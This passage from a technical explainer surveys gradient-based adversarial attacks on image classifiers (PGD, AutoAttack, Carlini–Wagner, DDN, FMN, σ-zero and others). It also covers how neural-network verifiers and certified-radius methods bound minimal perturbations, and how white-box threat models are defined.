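| 1 | (−0.22, −0.45) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2 | (−0.37, −0.92) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 3 | (−0.28, −1.01) | 1.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | (−0.19, −1.03) | 1.05 | −0.06 |
| 5 | (−0.12, −1.04) | 1.05 | −0.08 |

The third step would have made the perturbation 1.48 long, but the projection shrinks all of it by 29%, including the useless movement in x₁. After that, the gradient points almost entirely along x₂, so each new step adds useful movement in x₂ while each projection shrinks the movement in x₁. PGD changes the label within a budget that DeepFool's perturbation exceeds.

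PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD does, and called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". Their experiments did not rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that gradients rarely lead to.

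### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

The conjecture did not always hold on other networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two reasons why PGD can fail badly. The first is that the attacker has to choose a fixed step size, and a given size suits some networks better than others. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When the network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

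One defended CIFAR-10 network had gradients of zero for almost every input value. Dividing all its logits by a constant changed no label but made the gradients usable again, and the same PGD attack then fooled the network on many more images.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

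To fix the loss, they divided the gap between logits by another gap:

loss = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. With logits of 10, 6 and 2 and the first class correct, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this loss, but it would make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

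AutoAttack combines these ideas with two older attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses linear approximations of the boundary, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and sends the network up to 5,000 inputs.

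Each run of the first three attacks lasts 100 iterations. An image counts as fooled if any of the four succeeds within ε. The settings are the same for every network, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with non-random defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks. The four attacks failed on different networks. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89% of images correctly classified, while the version with the new loss left none. Both versions use gradients, so the choice of loss alone can determine whether a search succeeds. On another network, FAB found no adversarial perturbations, but Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79% to 20%.

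Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did much better, with a robust accuracy of 44.0% compared with the reported 47.0%. Their conjecture seems roughly right for networks like those they studied, but not for defences that make gradients vanish.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-norm problem and to the penalty method, but they examined each of its parts. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

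‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where f(x′) is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, or zero if the target is already ahead. The constant c now multiplies the second term, so a larger c puts less weight on size.

In the earlier linear example, with a score of 20 and a weight vector of length 5, moving a distance s straight towards the boundary adds s² to the total and reduces f from 20 to 20 − 5s. With c = 1, the total is lowest at s = 2.5, where the label has not yet changed. With c = 1.6 or more, it is lowest at s = 4, exactly on the boundary. Moving further would only increase s², because f is already zero.

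In a deep network, a very large c makes the early steps follow the steepest decrease in f regardless of distance, which may lead to a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes got larger. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a change within 5% of the best available from any c, and in 98% of cases the change was within 30%.

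#### Seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 MNIST cases, trying 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each. The table shows five of the seven choices, for randomly chosen target classes. The average size includes only successful attacks.

| Objective | Average ℓ2 size | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed logit gap | 3.53 | 100% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
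| Amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |

The small average in the last row is misleading, since that objective failed on more than half of the cases, presumably the harder ones.

Carlini and Wagner's measurements don't support their statement that cross-entropy is the worst objective. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with changes about a quarter larger than those from the logit gap. They also report a factor of three in quality between the best and worst objectives. That difference appears, for example, when the attack aims at the easiest class and clips pixels to the valid range. The average size of the change is then 2.18 with the logit gap and 6.52 with the shortfall from 0.5.

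They explain the differences by arguing that, for some objectives, no single c suits the whole path from the original image to the adversarial example. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along this path, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. With two classes and a logit gap of 14, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and a small increase in its logit raises the probability by less than a millionth of that increase. When the two logits are equal, the same increase raises the probability by about a quarter of the increase.

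An objective based on this probability needs an enormous c to start the search. Near the boundary, that c is far too large, so distance no longer affects the search. When the objective was the probability's shortfall from 0.5, the average c was about a million. The logit gap avoids this problem because its slope stays roughly constant along the path.

They extend this explanation to cross-entropy, where it seems less convincing. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability, which is steep where the probability is flat. This may be why cross-entropy never failed in the test.

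#### Keeping the image valid

Each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping it after every step can confuse optimisers that build up momentum, because the image is no longer where the optimiser left it. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, since pushing a pixel further past 1 then changes nothing. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by optimising a new variable w for each pixel value:

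x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. For the logit gap, clipping after each step instead of using tanh produced changes of almost the same size, while clipping inside the objective made them 12% to 24% larger.

The attack can also start from several random points near the image to avoid poor local minima. The ℓ0 distance has no useful gradient, so to minimize it Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run they freeze pixels that contribute little, and they stop when the attack can no longer succeed using the remaining pixels. This gives a set of pixels that the procedure can't reduce further, though a smaller set may exist.

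### Replacing the search over c

The binary search makes the attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, so no default value could suit them all.

Their attack, DDN, drops the penalty and borrows the projection from PGD. It works as follows:

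1. Take a step of a set length in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the previous image already had a new label, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise enlarge it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its length equals the radius, and clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Repeat, and at the end return the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

The gradient determines only the direction, and the current label determines only whether the radius grows or shrinks. In the example with f(x) = x₁x₂, the radius would hover around 1 while the rescaling removed the sideways drift. DDN also uses cross-entropy, but it scales every gradient to the same length, so changes in the steepness of the loss don't affect the size of the steps. (A gradient of exactly zero would still stop it.)

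Rony and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | Average ℓ2 size | Gradients per image | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 0.47 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| Carlini–Wagner, at most 100 iterations | 0.99 | 48 | 5 minutes |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 0.38 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.36 | 1,000 | 99 minutes |

With 100 iterations, DDN failed on 0.4% of the images, and with 300 it fooled the network on all of them. On MNIST, the full Carlini–Wagner search found slightly smaller changes, averaging 1.40 compared with 1.42 for DDN's longest run. So DDN's main advantage is speed. Rony and colleagues tuned the Carlini–Wagner settings for the 100-iteration run, but its result still shows how much that attack depends on a long search.

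#### Adapting the radius under any norm

DDN works only for ℓ2, but FMN, the method from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), applies the same principle to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the search starts with no perturbation and an infinite radius. It then alternates between adjusting the radius, which it reduces as long as the image has a new label, and taking a PGD step within the current radius.

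*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* reports that FMN consistently found smaller changes than competing ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it only matched its competitors, particularly on defended networks whose gradients may be unreliable. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) therefore kept the radius rule but let users choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for the PGD step. This brings back some of the tuning that a fixed recipe avoids.

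In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used FMN's rule to turn Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack. They set the starting radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. The radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success, and grows after a failure. One run replaces a series of Auto-PGD runs at different budgets.

#### Adjusting the penalty during the search

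Another way to avoid the binary search is to keep the penalty but adjust its weight as the search runs. In the linear example, the right weight was 1.6. The search can start with a small weight, raise it while the image still has its old label, and lower it once the label has changed. In optimisation theory, the weighted sum of size and penalty is called a Lagrangian, and the weight is called a multiplier.

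ALMA, the attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), builds on a standard method of this type, which adds an extra penalty for violating the constraint. The standard version was too slow to compete, because it nearly completes an optimisation before each update of the multiplier. ALMA updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step, and averages the multiplier over recent steps to keep it stable. It doesn't need a projection, so it can minimise measures of distance for which projection would be hard. Besides ℓ1 and ℓ2, these include CIEDE2000, a formula for colour differences, and LPIPS, which compares images using another neural network.

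*PDPGD* (2021) treats the same problem as a game between two players. At every step, one player changes the perturbation to make the Lagrangian smaller, and the other changes the multiplier to make it larger. If the label hasn't changed, the second player gains by raising the multiplier. This increases the penalty for failing to change the label, which pushes the first player towards the boundary.

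PDPGD also handles norms that have corners, where ordinary gradients work badly. After each gradient step, it takes a separate proximal step that reduces the norm directly. For ℓ1, this step moves every entry of the perturbation towards zero by a fixed amount, and entries no larger than that amount become exactly zero. With an amount of 0.1, the perturbation (0.30, −0.05, 0.02, −0.20) becomes (0.20, 0, 0, −0.10).

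### Changing only a few pixels

Under ℓ0 the difficulty is that a count is flat. A pixel counts as changed whether it moves by 0.5 or by 0.001, so shrinking a change brings no reward until it reaches exactly zero. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth formula:

sum over all values of rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and no change contributes nothing. The formula therefore comes close to the true count when the changes are large, but its gradient still pushes small changes towards zero. The attack first lowers the loss until the label changes, then reduces the approximate count, and goes back to lowering the loss whenever the old label returns. In the attack suites that Scionis and colleagues assembled, σ-zero received most of the computation for ℓ0, while the new version of Auto-PGD dominated for ℓ1.

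PGD is less practical under ℓ1 because no simple formula gives the projection, the nearest point of the ε-ball. Frank–Wolfe methods don't need this projection. At each step they find the point of the ball that would be best if the loss were linear, and move part of the way towards it. Any point between two points of the ball is also in the ball, so the perturbation never leaves it. Under ℓ1, the best point for a linear loss puts the whole perturbation on the single value with the largest gradient, so each step changes at most one value that wasn't already perturbed.

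Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10. With ten steps on a ResNet-56 network, Frank–Wolfe changed 2.8 values per image on average, while PGD changed almost all 3,072. Frank–Wolfe was also about a hundred times faster. But accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 92.1% with Frank–Wolfe and to 94.2% with PGD. The sizes of the changes to an image could add up to at most a quarter of one value's range. The test shows that concentrating the change works better than spreading it at such a small budget, but it provides little evidence of how the methods compare when most images can be fooled.

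Their results for a vision transformer are weaker still. Five steps lowered its accuracy from 97.28% to 97.21%. The ten-step accuracies are identical to those for ResNet-56, which looks like a copying error. More elaborate Frank–Wolfe variants brought no clear improvement on either network.

At larger budgets, attacks depend much less on concentrating the change in a few values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. They tested three attacks, including FMN and Auto-PGD, on six undefended networks. In all 18 combinations of attack and network, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, with a median of 97%. The largest single change typically fell by 80%. Results differed on some networks trained to resist attacks, and on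 two of them Auto-PGD kept its success rate only without a cap.

The search has to enforce the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues ran FMN without a cap and clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on only 4% of images. When they enforced the cap during the search, it succeeded on 92%, because it could compensate for the limit on some pixels by changing others.

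On a vision transformer for ImageNet, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation within the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples on at least 15% of the images. The cap made the search easier even though it allowed fewer perturbations.

The table compares the methods and the computation each needs per image. Scionis and colleagues set the limit of 500 steps per run for the newer minimum-norm attacks. Any of these searches can stop at a local optimum.

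| Method | Norm | Problem | Typical cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS penalty method | ℓ2 | Minimum-norm | A full optimisation for each c | Slow; settles in a poor local minimum |
| Fast gradient sign | ℓ∞ | Fixed-budget | 1 gradient | Gradient changes along the step |
| PGD | Mainly ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Fixed-budget | Tens to hundreds of gradients | Unsuitable step size; vanishing gradient |
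| AutoAttack | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Fixed-budget | Up to about 7,600 forward and backward passes | Gives an answer for only one ε |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2, with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions | Minimum-norm | Tens of thousands of gradients | Much larger changes if cut short |
| DDN | ℓ2 | Minimum-norm | 100 to 1,000 gradients | Misses a few images in short runs |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimum-norm | Up to 500 steps | Unreliable gradients on defended networks |
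| ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2, perceptual distances | Minimum-norm | Up to 500 steps | Step size that doesn't suit the distance |
| PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimum-norm | Up to 500 steps | Changes too many pixels under ℓ0 with its standard correction |
| σ-zero | ℓ0 | Minimum-norm | Up to 500 steps | Minimises an approximate count |
| Frank–Wolfe | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Fixed-budget | About 10 gradients | Few successes at the small ℓ1 budgets tested |

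## How can anyone tell that a change is the smallest possible?

An attack can't prove by itself that the perturbation it finds is the smallest possible. If it changes a label with a perturbation of length 0.5, the minimal distance is at most 0.5, but the attack may have missed a shorter perturbation. Ruling that out requires a proof that every input within some distance of the original, called a certified radius, keeps the same label. The attack gives an upper bound on the minimal distance, and the proof gives a lower bound. A perturbation is provably the smallest only if the two bounds are equal.

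The uncertainty also affects the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 for three images. At ε = 0.45, the measured robustness is 2/3. If a better attack lowers the second distance to 0.4, the measured robustness drops to 1/3, although the network has not changed. If someone then certifies a radius of 0.3 for the second image, its true minimal distance must lie between 0.3 and 0.4. Later attacks may still lower the curve between those two values of ε, but this image will count as robust at ε = 0.25 against any attack.

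### Checking every case

Exact methods mostly deal with networks of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find the lowest score within a given region. A verifier can therefore check the possible combinations of states one by one.

Take again the small network with the score 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 6 at the point (3, 1). Can an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1.2 bring the score down to zero? Within that budget, x₁ lies between 1.8 and 4.2, and x₂ between −0.2 and 2.2. The first ReLU's input is then at least 1.6, so this unit is always on. The second one's input can be anything from −0.4 to 4.4, which leaves two cases:

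- If the second ReLU is on, the score is x₁ + 3x₂, which is at least 1.2.
- If it is off, the score is 2(x₁ + x₂), and x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so the score is at least 7.2.

The score stays positive in both cases, so 1.2 is a certified radius. A perturbation of size 1.5 reaches the boundary, at (1.5, −0.5). Repeating the check at budgets between 1.2 and 1.5 would bring the lower bound as close to 1.5 as needed.

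Interval arithmetic takes less computation because it tracks only the range of each unit. The first unit outputs at least 1.6 and the second at most 4.4, so the score is at least 2 × 1.6 − 4.4 = −1.2. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't settle whether the point is robust. The bound is too low because the first unit is lowest when x₁ is 1.8, while the second is highest when x₁ is 4.2, and x₁ can't be both. Interval arithmetic certifies this point only for budgets below 1.0, although the true distance is 1.5. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such methods incomplete because they leave some robust images undecided. A complete verifier settles every image if it has enough time.

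Their own verifier is complete. For each undecided ReLU, with an input z between l and u, it introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires the output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, a standard type of problem with good commercial solvers. The solver branches on the values of a and can often discard a whole branch without checking every combination in it.

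*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gets the same answers with a different method, which extends the classic simplex algorithm for linear programming. The method lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so 100 undecided ReLUs can give about 10³⁰. A better algorithm might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues turned logic puzzles into networks to prove that the general problem is NP-complete.

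The puzzles, known as 3-SAT, ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Let each variable be an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is then enough to check the clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

This is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all the clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the input solves the puzzle. (Additional ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that could always decide quickly whether any input reaches this sum could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody knows how to do that, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible.

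Even approximating the smallest change is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the minimal ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. These theorems cover the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a network trained on pictures than for one built to encode a logic puzzle.

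### What size of network can verifiers handle?

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks with 300 ReLUs, prototypes for a system that prevents collisions between unmanned aircraft. Tjeng and colleagues tested their verifier on networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs. On the largest, a CIFAR-10 network, it reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images.

This was possible because most ReLUs stay in one state throughout a small region around an image. In one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, only 312 per image were undecided on average, and an image took 46 seconds. Another network had just 500 ReLUs, but 298 were undecided. It took 312 seconds per image, and about a sixth of the test images remained unsettled. The training method also mattered. Of two networks with the same architecture, one took 136 seconds per image, while the other, trained with a method designed to make robustness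 provable, took 3.5 seconds.

For the current state of the art, there is an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The best tools did as follows on three sets of image classifiers:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled by the best tool |
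|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some of its questions allow only one pixel to change, and Ladner and colleagues don't give the sizes of the changes. The two ResNet sets are harder than a random sample, because their designers removed the images that a simple method could certify. Each question also concerns one fixed region, so finding a minimal distance takes a series of questions, which get harder as the region's edge approaches the boundary.

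When a verifier runs out of time on some images, it can be impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report a run of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with ε = 2/255 under ℓ∞ and 1,000 seconds per image. For one network, it proved 66.0% of the images robust and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, it proved 60.3% robust and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. Either network could be the more robust one, even though both were trained in a way meant to make certification easier.

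Verifiers are software, and their proofs can be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, made none. On a set of small vision transformers, one tool declared all 200 images robust, while α,β-CROWN verified only 123. The set's designers had already removed nearly every image for which they could find an adversarial example, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

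Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers run them with limited precision, so an input extremely close to the boundary may get a different label in practice. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

### How close do attacks come to the proven minimum?

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to measure how much larger the Carlini–Wagner attack's changes are than the smallest possible ones. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, which still classified 97% of digits correctly. For each of ten images, they targeted all nine wrong labels, making 90 searches for each network and norm.

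Every search began with the attack's distance as the upper bound and zero as the lower bound. Reluplex then checked a distance between the two. If it found an adversarial example, the upper bound fell, and if it proved that there was none, the lower bound rose. The search ended when the bounds were less than 0.001 apart. A search that starts from an ℓ∞ distance of 0.042 takes about six rounds. The ℓ1 searches needed more rounds because they started from larger distances, and each round was slower because measuring ℓ1 distance added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

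The table covers only the searches that finished. The last column is the average of the improvements in the individual searches, so it can differ from the ratio of the averages in the two columns before it.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Proven minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
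| Ordinary training, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six searches are too few to support a conclusion, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. The other rows suggest that a good attack typically comes within about 12% of the minimum on a network this small. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a worse local minimum. Starting from random points nearby hardly helped, but the same search found the true minimum after a small step towards it. If the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly on that image for the others too.

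The attack's errors had less effect on a comparison of the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished for both, adversarial training raised the attack's average distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the average proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165. Both slightly more than quadrupled. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training shortened the minimal distance.

Tjeng and colleagues checked PGD, the standard fixed-budget attack, in a similar way. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test images; the exact figure was 4.38%. On a network trained for ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.2%, but the exact figure was 49.0%, so it missed adversarial examples for nearly a tenth of the images. It was most likely to miss them for images whose minimal distance was close to ε. So an attack with small errors in distance can still be badly wrong about robust accuracy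 if many images have minimal distances close to the chosen budget.

### Certified radii without an exact search

A lower bound can take much less computation than the exact minimum. A Lipschitz constant gives one: it is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than L·d. If the score is s, no perturbation shorter than s/L can bring it to zero.

Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives one such constant. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the small network, the first layer stretches vectors by at most √2 and the second by at most √5, so L = √10. At (3, 1) the score is 6, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 6/√10, or about 1.90. The DeepFool step from this point, (−0.6, −1.8), has exactly this length and ends on the boundary, so the upper and lower bounds are equal, and no shorter perturbation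 exists.

The certified radius rarely equals the true distance. At (1, 3), the same network has a score of 8 and the method certifies a radius of 2.53, but the true distance is 2.83. The calculation assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can, and in a deep network these overestimates multiply from layer to layer. Szegedy and colleagues proposed the bound in 2013. When Weng and colleagues computed it for deep networks, it was often close to zero.

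Weng and colleagues got better results by looking only at the region around the image. They enclosed each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Because these bounds are linear in z, they preserve information about how each unit depends on the inputs, which interval arithmetic discards. In the example with ε = 1.2, they give a lower bound of 1.0 on the score, compared with −1.2 from interval arithmetic and an exact minimum of 1.2. On small MNIST networks, the certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact distances, but the method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Tjeng and colleagues also found that the best certified ℓ∞ radii were less than half the true distances. A low certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile.

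Another option is to limit L during training. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) combine a deep network, which converts an image into a shorter list of numbers, with a simple classifier that compares this list with stored examples. They prove that if the classifier is robust within a distance ε and the network has a Lipschitz constant L near the image, the whole system is robust within ε/L. To keep L low, they add random noise to the training images and penalise the network whenever its output moves too far. The network might still exceed the limit at a point that nobody sampled, so they call the robustness they measured empirical, not certified. Computing L exactly would remove this uncertainty, but that is NP-hard even for two layers.

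Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers at all. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

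The formula comes from the worst case. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and it lowers the winning label's probability most when a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the copies with that label from the rest. Shifting the cloud a distance d towards that boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals the certified radius. Any other arrangement of the labels leaves the probability at least as high.

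In practice p is an estimate, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to 1.23. Certifying a larger radius takes more copies, each of which requires another run of the network.

The method works for networks of any size, but it certifies the vote, not the network. The original network, run once on the image without noise, may still have an adversarial example well inside the certified radius. Smoothing therefore doesn't provide the missing lower bound for a perturbation that DeepFool or another attack found on that network.

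### Comparing attacks with the best known result

For most large classifiers, researchers have to judge attacks without knowing the true minimum. AttackBench, the comparison in which DeepFool scored poorly, uses the best result of any attack on each image instead. The robustness curve from these best results is called the attack frontier. As Scionis and colleagues explain, an attack's score depends on the areas under the curves:

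score = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_frontier)

A₀ is what the area would be if no attack had succeeded, and all the areas are measured up to the ε where the frontier reaches zero. In the example with three images, suppose the best known distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1, and the attack under test found 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. The areas are then 1.1 for A₀, 0.6 for the attack and 0.567 for the frontier, which gives a score of 0.94. An attack can score well even if its perturbation for one image is 25% longer than the best known.

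Different attacks do best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues combined them. They measured computation in queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network, and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the score most per query. They used 17 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models to choose the combinations, and 13 others to test them. The table shows the number of test models on which the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, using 12,000 queries per image.

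| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

The whole-curve comparison can make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve dips below one of these lines, the comparison overstates the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison at a single ε avoids this problem and confirms the advantage under ℓ2, where the robust accuracy of one ImageNet model fell from 20.3% with AutoAttack to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average.

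Rankings of defences change with ε, so Scionis and colleagues ranked defences by the area under the whole curve. This ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first of 20 under ℓ∞ came 16th under ℓ2.

The frontier is only the best result of known attacks. If the second image's true minimal distance were 0.3, equal to its certified radius, the attack that scored 0.94 should have scored 0.88, and the frontier should have scored 0.94 instead of a perfect 1. Running the same attacks with more queries can't reveal how large this error is. All the attacks that Scionis and colleagues combined use gradients, and they acknowledge that the results aren't reliable for defences that obscure gradients. The MNIST experiment with Reluplex also suggests that attacks following similar gradients may all miss the same perturbation, since gradient descent there missed the minimum for several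 targets of the same image.

This affects a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend. If a new defence's curve after, say, 4,000 queries is already lower than an established defence's after 12,000, they argue that one can reject the new defence at once, because further queries can only lower its curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it even further. To prove that one network is more robust than another at a given ε, one needs an upper bound on the weaker network's robustness and a lower bound on the stronger one's, and attacks provide only upper bounds.

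## Why assume that the adversary knows the whole network?

Gradient attacks and exact verifiers need the network's weights, which many real attackers don't have. Researchers usually assume full knowledge anyway, partly because secret weights can leak. The more important reason is that the assumption lets them measure the robustness of the network itself, regardless of what a particular attacker knows.

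### Full knowledge, limited power

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the adversary wants, knows and can change. The white-box assumption expands only the adversary's knowledge. The adversary can read every weight but can't alter the weights or tamper with the training data or the software that loads the picture. An adversary who could rewrite the weights wouldn't need to perturb the picture. Carlini and colleagues exclude such powers to tamper with the system because no defence could withstand an adversary without limits.

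Even a white-box adversary doesn't know the random numbers that some defences draw afresh each time they process an image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that the adversary knows the distribution of these numbers but can't predict the draws.

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, distinguish three levels of knowledge:

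| Adversary | What the adversary knows | Usual way to find a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and the defence | Follow the network's own gradients |
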